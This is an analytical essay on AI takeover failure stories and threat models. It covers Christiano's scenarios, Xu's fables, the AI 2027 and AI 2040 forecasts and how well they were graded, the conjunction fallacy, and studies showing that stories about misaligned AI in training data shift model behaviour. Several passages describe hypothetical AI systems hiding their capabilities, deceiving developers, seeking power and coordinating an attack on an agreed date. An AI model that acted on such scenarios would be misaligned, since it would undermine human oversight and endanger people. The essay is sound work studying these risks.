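By 2021 there were enough stories of AI takeover that it was hard to see how they differed. Sam Clarke and Sammy Martin compared seven of them in *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios*, published that September, and found that three variables were enough to tell them apart:

- whether AI capabilities jump suddenly
- whether one system takes over or many do
- what kind of misaligned goals the systems have

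Christiano's Part I and Part II, for instance, both involve many systems and no sudden jump. They differ in the third variable. In Part I the systems pursue badly chosen targets that people gave them, while in Part II they pursue goals that emerged in training.

This helps test proposals because a precaution often works for only one value of a variable. For example, watching for a single lab that races far ahead would do little to prevent either half of Christiano's story.

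A year later, in *Threat Model Literature Review* (2022), researchers at DeepMind sorted a larger set of threat models, including more formal arguments, by technical cause and by how that cause leads to catastrophe. One cause is *specification gaming*, where a system exploits flaws in the feedback it gets. Another is *goal misgeneralization*, where the feedback was right but the system competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations. For some threat models, they also separated the *development model* (how people build the AI) from the *risk model* (how it then causes a catastrophe).

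The separation made gaps easier to see. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had broken the case for power-seeking AI into six claims and multiplied their probabilities to get about 5% by 2070. The reviewers liked the breakdown but noted that it didn't explain how anyone would come to build such systems, which made it hard to turn into research questions. They complained that Christiano's Part II didn't specify which systems people had automated, so they couldn't judge how likely the chain of failures was. They also asked why governments wouldn't simply require humans to make military decisions. Cotra's threat model specified how the AI would be developed. In it, a company in a hurry trains one system on human feedback across many tasks and takes only the obvious precautions. The reviewers praised its clear assumptions, though they thought the particular training method might be unnecessary detail.

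Schemes like these cover only the stories someone thought to include. In "Memetic Warfare" and "Totalitarian Lock-In", the AI does what people tell it, so neither fable has a value for Clarke and Martin's third variable.

### Vignettes

So far the question has been whether something *could* go wrong. Forecasters need more realistic stories because they want to know what will probably happen. In June 2021, the month after Xu's post, *Vignettes workshop* (Kokotajlo, 2021) invited people to spend two days writing plausible future histories and criticizing the implausible parts of each other's. For example, a critic might ask whether the US government would do something at that point, or why and how twenty nations would promise each other not to build a certain kind of AI. Writers needed neither literary talent nor realistic views, because the plan was to "get down what you have and improve it".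 People who didn't want to write could come just to criticize.

He ran the event with Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. In AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021), writers draft a story, ask for comments on its realism, revise it, and repeat until few complaints remain. One purpose was to check that abstract views about AI, including hopeful ones, have at least one concrete version that makes sense. Someone who believes that AI will probably cause extinction, or that it will turn out safe, should be able to write down a way for that to happen.

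The weakness is that critics stop complaining when they run out of ideas or get tired. AI Impacts also had no systematic way of choosing which scenarios to write, so the collection can't show how likely each kind of future is.

Kokotajlo later founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and developed the approach much further. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the whole draft and started again. The scenario was a forecast, and its accuracy is a separate matter.

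### Testing a policy

The group's next project was a plan for the US government, which it wanted to test by writing it out as a scenario. In October 2025 the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommended that everyone with a policy proposal do the same. To apply *scenario scrutiny*, you try to write a plausible scenario in which your policy makes things better, and see whether you run into trouble. If a policy's supporters can't come up with one, that counts heavily against it. In a sense this reverses Christiano's worst-case test, in which he rejects a method if he can find one plausible story where it fails.

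Passing is therefore a much weaker result. The AI Futures Project compares the test to asking construction firms to submit a blueprint with their bids. A firm needs a blueprint to be considered seriously, but having one isn't enough to win the contract.

One proposal is to make AI companies legally liable for the harm they cause. Suppose a company is using an AI called Agent-4 to speed up its research 50-fold and isn't sure whether Agent-4 is aligned, while a Chinese rival is two months behind. The company may lose control of Agent-4 if it goes ahead, but it will lose its lead if it stops. It's hard to see how liability helps at this point, since there may be no one left to sue if the company loses control. A supporter could reply that they were worried about a different scenario, or that liability was only meant to solve part of the problem. According to the authors, both answers are reasonable,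 and it's useful to have people give them explicitly.

Testing a proposal with a failure story mostly means asking what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium. In equilibrium, every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. A treaty may look good only because its author forgot that the countries that signed it would look for ways out.

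The authors' best example comes from their own draft. They wanted the US and China to agree to pause AI development before either had a "superhuman coder". While writing this down, they realized that a robust agreement would be much more difficult unless each side could check how the other was using its chips, and that much of the technology for checking didn't exist yet. So they added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" earlier in the story. This also changed what they wanted governments to do now, because if a pause needs technology that takes time to build, work on it has to start before the pause is politically possible.

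### "AI 2040: Plan A"

The AI Futures Project published the finished scenario, *AI 2040*, on 9 July 2026. In it, the US and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. The group would otherwise have expected superintelligence in 2030, according to its launch post. It presents the plan's adoption as a recommendation and the consequences as a prediction.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who contributed some of Plan A's text, explains the scenario's rules. By design, America makes only good choices, while everyone else has to behave believably, which includes cheating when it benefits them. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down existing ones, and move them to data centers that both sides can audit. The monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare.

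The authors estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. In a more abstract proposal, this would probably count as success. Because the scenario has to keep going, the authors had to ask what China does with the other 1.5%. They assume that it secretly trains the most dangerous AI it can, and calculate that it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. So the deal has a rough deadline, and an agreement that just stopped AI research for fifty years would probably fail. This is one of their reasons for recommending slow progress over an indefinite halt. (Another is that arms control treaties tend to fall apart.)

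Verification is still a bottleneck because the tools aren't ready to deploy (David (in Somerville), *Recent work on AI workload verification*, 1 December 2026). If countries agreed to stop training now, they would probably have to switch off their data centers and check on each other with inspectors and satellites.

Critics have mostly objected to the scenario's political assumptions. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that nobody can stress-test a policy while assuming the political transformation it depends on. By his account, individual authors gave Plan A only a 3–15% chance of happening. The group's own question about equilibrium raises the same problem, since the US government is the only actor in the scenario that doesn't have to follow its incentives. I think he is right, but the exercise can still show whether the plan would work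 if the US adopted it, and a plan that fails even then isn't worth the political effort.

Writing everything out also produced a list of unsolved problems, some of which Thomas Larsen published the next day in the AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*. One is whether the deal should ban AI superweapons. A country that cheats on a ban may gain a military advantage, but without a ban there may be an arms race that destroys the planet. Larsen also noted that nobody had publicly worked through any rival plan in nearly as much depth, and asked for scenarios about an indefinite halt, limits on chip stocks and a single international project. Until someone writes them, comparisons will be somewhat unfair to Plan A, because its rivals' difficulties are still hidden.

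### Where a fable is enough

A fable can serve in a worst-case test because the story only has to be possible. Suppose someone proposes to watch AI systems closely and trust them with the economy once they have behaved well for decades. "Mayan Calendar" is a counterexample, even though nobody expects an attack on New Year's Eve in 2100. Its unexplained nanotechnology is a flaw, but one can repair the fable the way Christiano repaired his story about atoms. Systems that already run nearly the whole economy could do enormous damage on an agreed date without nanotechnology or any other secret weapon.

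A fable can also show that a list of threat models is missing a variable. Vignettes and scenario scrutiny need more realism, because they depend on how particular governments and companies would respond, and when. "Arms Race" already contains the problem that the AI Futures Project ran into with its pause, which is that countries won't trust a ban nobody can verify. Anyone who had taken the fable seriously would have known to ask about verification. But the AI Futures Project needed a story with dates and numbers to find out that the work had to start years before the deal, or how long a country could hide 1.5% of the chips.

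## How failure stories mislead, and what the evidence shows

A failure story can work well as a test and still leave its readers with worse beliefs than before. Critics and some of the people who write these stories have described several ways this can happen, and there is now a fair amount of evidence on some of them.

### Detail makes a story more convincing and less likely

Under the *conjunction rule*, several events together are never more probable than any one of them alone. In symbols, P(A and B) ≤ P(A), because A happens in every case where both happen. So adding an event to a story can't make it more probable and nearly always makes it less so, even though the addition often makes the story easier to believe.

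In 1983 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman described an experiment on 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. They asked one group how likely the US and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations completely during the following year. They asked the others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. Adding the invasion more than tripled the estimate, when it should have lowered it.

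The forecasters can be partly defended, because each of them saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. The mention of Poland may have reminded people of a route to the suspension that the other group had overlooked, in which case the low estimate was the mistake. This is roughly why Xu thought unlikely stories were worth telling. But people also make the error when they see both options. Asked about a man picked at random from a health survey, 58% of 115 students thought he was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack.

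Counting cases makes people much less likely to rate a combination of events as more probable than one of those events alone. In Tversky and Kahneman's heart attack problem, 65% of people gave the combination a higher number than the heart attack alone when asked for percentages, but only 25% did when asked how many men out of 100. A reader of "Mayan Calendar" could do the same by asking in how many of 100 futures AI systems attack together, and in how many of those they attack at midnight on New Year's Eve in 2100.

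The same mistake can make one long story seem more likely than many short ones. Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones did. The chance of the whole story is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Suppose there are also nine independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 2% chance. The chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17%. The long story seems plausible because every step is likely, and each of the nine routes seems unlikely, but at least one of the nine is more likely to happen than the whole long story.

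Xu tells nine fables, but the 2% is made up, and the fables aren't independent, since several rely on AI systems hiding what they can do. Multiplying probabilities can also mislead in the other direction, because a critic can make almost anything look improbable by splitting it into enough steps, especially if the critic overlooks possible ways around a failed step.

Yudkowsky criticized failure stories long before he co-wrote one. When he tried to discuss advanced AI, people kept bringing up *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*. In his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he says that stories don't use probability distributions. A novelist can't give the hero a titanium sword with 30% probability and a crowbar with 20%, and has to pick one even when the honest answer is "I don't know". He also says that audiences don't believe the film, but treat it as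 if it had happened on another planet and ask whether the same thing will happen here.

He thinks most of the damage happens before anyone weighs evidence. Suppose picking out one detailed future takes 100 bits of information, where each bit halves the number of possibilities. Someone with 98 bits has only four possibilities left, so nearly all the work is finding which futures deserve attention. People who start by asking "Will it be like *The Matrix*?" skip that work.

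This is a good argument against treating a failure story as a forecast, but a much weaker one against using it as a counterexample. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and establish that an outcome is feasible. A worst-case test requires only feasibility, and an extra detail does no harm if the story would work without it. People go wrong when they forget which kind of claim they were making. They can base both "This training method could fail" and "AI will probably kill us this way" on the same story, but the conjunction rule is a problem only for the second claim.

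### One vivid story can crowd out the others

The AI Futures Project worries about its own method for much the same reason Wei Dai worried about vivid stories. It calls anchoring on a particular scenario "perhaps the biggest risk" of writing one, because even the author's best guess about the future may not be very likely. An author who has spent months on one scenario can imagine it much more easily than the alternatives, and people tend to rate easily imagined events as more probable. Being concrete may also make authors more confident while they are still confused about whatever they glossed over.

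This is hard to fix in a story because, as the group points out, it's awkward to write "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI". Readers therefore can't tell from a scenario which events its author is sure of or which ones the outcome depends on, and they may argue about details that don't matter. The group tries to reduce the problem by adding footnotes and supplements, and by writing several scenarios with different starting points.

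There's some evidence on whether famous stories had crowded out others among researchers. In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), for their *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, wrote to 135 people who worked on AI safety or governance, and 75 replied. The survey asked them to suppose that AI *had* caused an existential catastrophe, and to give the probability of each of these scenarios:

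- a single hostile system quickly becomes able to take over the world, as in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*
- Part I of Christiano's story
- Part II of Christiano's story
- a war made worse by AI
- deliberate misuse of AI
- something else

The median answers were between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for "something else", so the field as a whole doesn't seem to favor one story. But individuals disagreed a lot. Every scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent, and 64% of respondents gave at least three scenarios 10% or less. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (picking answers at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds on a fair die).

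Crowding out is easier to see in what people had written. The Bostrom scenario had received far more scrutiny than the others, though respondents thought it about as likely, and most of the "something else" scenarios had no public write-up. So Dai seems to have been more right about what specialists paid attention to than about what they believed. These results are dated, since the survey came before the stories of 2021 and before there were good AI chatbots. Clarke and colleagues also said they would do many things differently if they ran it again.

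The closest recent equivalent is the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* from February 2026, which had 59 respondents. It asked where the field should put more resources, which differs from asking which risks are most likely, because people may want less spent on a likely risk if others already work on it. Forty-three respondents wanted more work on the risk of people using AI to seize power, as in "Totalitarian Lock-In", while opinion leaned slightly toward spending less on the risk of takeover by misaligned AI.

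The respondents were attending a summit, and a commenter complained that widely read memos on its reading list had promoted this concern. An organizer replied that attendees had upvoted such memos themselves, and that many had probably answered the survey before reading any. We can't tell from the data who is right. If the commenter is right, a few persuasive documents changed the priorities of the people who set them. Dai worries that stories can have the same effect.

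AI researchers in general don't seem to have catastrophe stuck in their minds. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports on a survey that asked over 4,000 of them, in more than 90 countries, what worried them most about AI. Only 3% gave existential risk as their answer. (The question allowed one worry each, so it can't show how many people have this one further down their list.)

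### Readers remember different events

Soon after Christiano posted "What failure looks like", Dylan Matthews wrote an article about it for the news site Vox. He described Part I as a story of "human irrelevance", not exactly extinction, in which people become agents of the machines they made. In his account of Part II, automated systems fail together and society breaks down, but highly persuasive machines are still around to give advice.

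The researcher Carl Shulman thought this left out the most important event. In a comment on Christiano's post, he argued that the post's phrasing "systematically misleads readers" into thinking that no robot armies seize control of the world. In his view, if AI systems with the wrong goals gain control, they will control or build the military forces that matter, and humans won't be able to fight back even if they unite. Shulman also noticed that Matthews, writing in Vox, had misunderstood where influence-seeking comes from. Matthews gave examples like winning over investors and members of Congress, and concluded that training would produce programs that are good at influencing *people*. Christiano had meant something closer to natural selection, in which systems that gain power spread unless someone weeds them out.

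Christiano agreed that Vox had made this mistake. He said he should probably change the word "influence", because control of the military was a central example of what he meant and people don't think of that when they hear the word. He also accepted that there had been a miscommunication about the end state. He called Part I misleading in one respect, because it describes the last period when anyone could still have changed course, and to an onlooker that period might be short, since a robot takeover might follow within about a year.

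He had left the armies out on purpose, though. He argued that by the time robot armies are killing everyone, "the ship is so sailed", and a sensible reader would blame whatever had gone wrong earlier. He also thought that a story with armies makes the problem look too easy, because readers conclude that AI developers just need to stop their systems from killing people. He considered that neither the important nor the interesting part of giving an AI a goal.

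Shulman answered that readers need to know both how the world gets onto a bad path and where that path leads, which seems right. A writer who wants readers to focus on the cause will cut the ending short, and some readers will then imagine a milder one. People in the field made similar mistakes. A summary on LessWrong renamed Part II "failure by enemy action", and a commenter objected that this suggests hatred or human enemies, when Christiano was describing systems that people had accidentally trained badly.

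Xu's fables probably do better here, because each ends bluntly and states its moral plainly. Readers of "Stealth Mode" are unlikely to miss that somebody takes over the world. But a moral only helps if it matches the plot, and several of Xu's morals don't quite match their stories.

### Grading the concrete stories

Christiano guessed that people avoid writing concrete stories because anything concrete is almost certainly wrong. Two such stories are now old enough to check.

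In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) tried to write the most realistic future history he could. He wrote a history of 2022, assumed it had happened, then wrote 2023, and continued this way to 2026. He worked in this order because most authors choose an ending and arrange the events to reach it, which isn't how real events unfold. The method avoids this bias, but the conjunction rule still applies. Even if each year had a 50% chance of being roughly right given the years before it, the chance of all five being roughly right would be about 3%.

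Kokotajlo's forecast did get details wrong, sometimes by being too cautious. He expected AI to play the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was already among the top 10% of players in an online league in November 2022.

"AI 2027", which Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is easier to grade because it has many more dates and numbers. Its stated goal was predictive accuracy. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, the scenario's rapid takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of filling 2027.

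In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at 70–90% and used 75% as a rough single figure. Some individual results from the two gradings are below.

| Prediction in "AI 2027" | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
| OpenAI earns $18 billion a year (annualized) by the end of 2025 | About $20 billion |
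| A leading AI company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | October 2025 |
| The leading US company is 3–9 months ahead of its rivals | 0–2 months |
| China merges its AI projects and makes computing power a top priority by mid-2026 | No sign of this by August 2026 |

The rise from 65% to 75% means less than it seems to. In February, a simple average of the 15 predictions would have been 75%, but seven were about computing power, so Lifland and colleagues averaged by category and got a lower figure. By August, they had dropped some expired predictions. Single measures can also move quickly. Company valuations went from 44% of the predicted pace to about on trend within a few months, according to a reply from the forecasters on Second Thoughts.

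Another problem is that the authors graded themselves. An outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027*, was if anything kinder. It found that the predictions for August 2025 came true in September, weeks late rather than months. A reader replied that the scenario had come out only in April. A few weeks is a large delay for a four-month forecast, and predicting four months ahead isn't that impressive.

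The latest assessment, Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), calls "AI 2027" one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. Todd relied on the August figures instead of grading the scenario again, and the AI Futures Project had published no newer grading by late November. He did add that the scenario has the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Superforecasters, who mostly gave numbers without a story, were further off about AI progress than the scenario was.

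Concrete stories are nearly always wrong, but this is a weak reason not to write them. "AI 2027" was wrong about China and about how close the race would be, but it still gave readers a better idea of 2026 than most vaguer forecasts did. Its timeline was also too early, as its authors had expected. They later explained that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI when they published, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

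The predictions whose dates have passed, though, are about revenue, benchmarks and coding agents. Getting those right is only weak evidence about whether AI systems will deceive their developers and take over, which is what people mostly remember from the scenario.

Nobody can grade Xu's fables this way because they have no timetable, so a bad one can circulate for decades without any event counting against it. "Mayan Calendar" gives a date, but only to illustrate coordination, not as a forecast. It makes no sense to ask whether "Steeper Curve" is running at 65% of the predicted pace. Readers can only check a fable's mechanism, for instance by looking at whether companies get more from using their best models than from selling them.

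### Stories as training data

Developers train language models on huge amounts of internet text, which includes many stories about AI systems betraying people. Some researchers worry that a model could learn from these stories how an AI is supposed to behave, and then behave that way. If so, writing failure stories would make failure slightly more likely.

Tice and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and varying how much of the training text discussed AI behaving well or badly. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models more misaligned. Adding documents about aligned AI reduced their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. The later training that turns a raw model into an assistant weakened both effects but didn't remove them.

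Anthropic has found something similar with larger models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026) further trained older Claude models on several kinds of material. Stories about AI systems behaving well reduced misbehavior, and so did documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehavior on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved test scores but not results on separate audits.

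Together, these two studies make it fairly likely that what people write about AI affects how models behave, but they don't show that any particular forum post does harm. Both teams used large sets of documents chosen for the purpose, while Xu's nine fables come to roughly a thousand words, or one part in ten billion of a ten-trillion-word training set. A text that people copy and discuss widely may have more influence than its length suggests, but Xu's post hasn't had that kind of attention.

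The results also suggest that adding more good examples to the training data, or filtering failure stories out of it, would be better than not publishing the stories, because people could still read and learn from them.

"Mayan Calendar" might be an exception, since publishing its date makes that date a slightly more obvious choice for AI systems to coordinate on. Neither experiment tested anything like this. The effect of one short fable is surely tiny, and anyone monitoring the systems can read it too.
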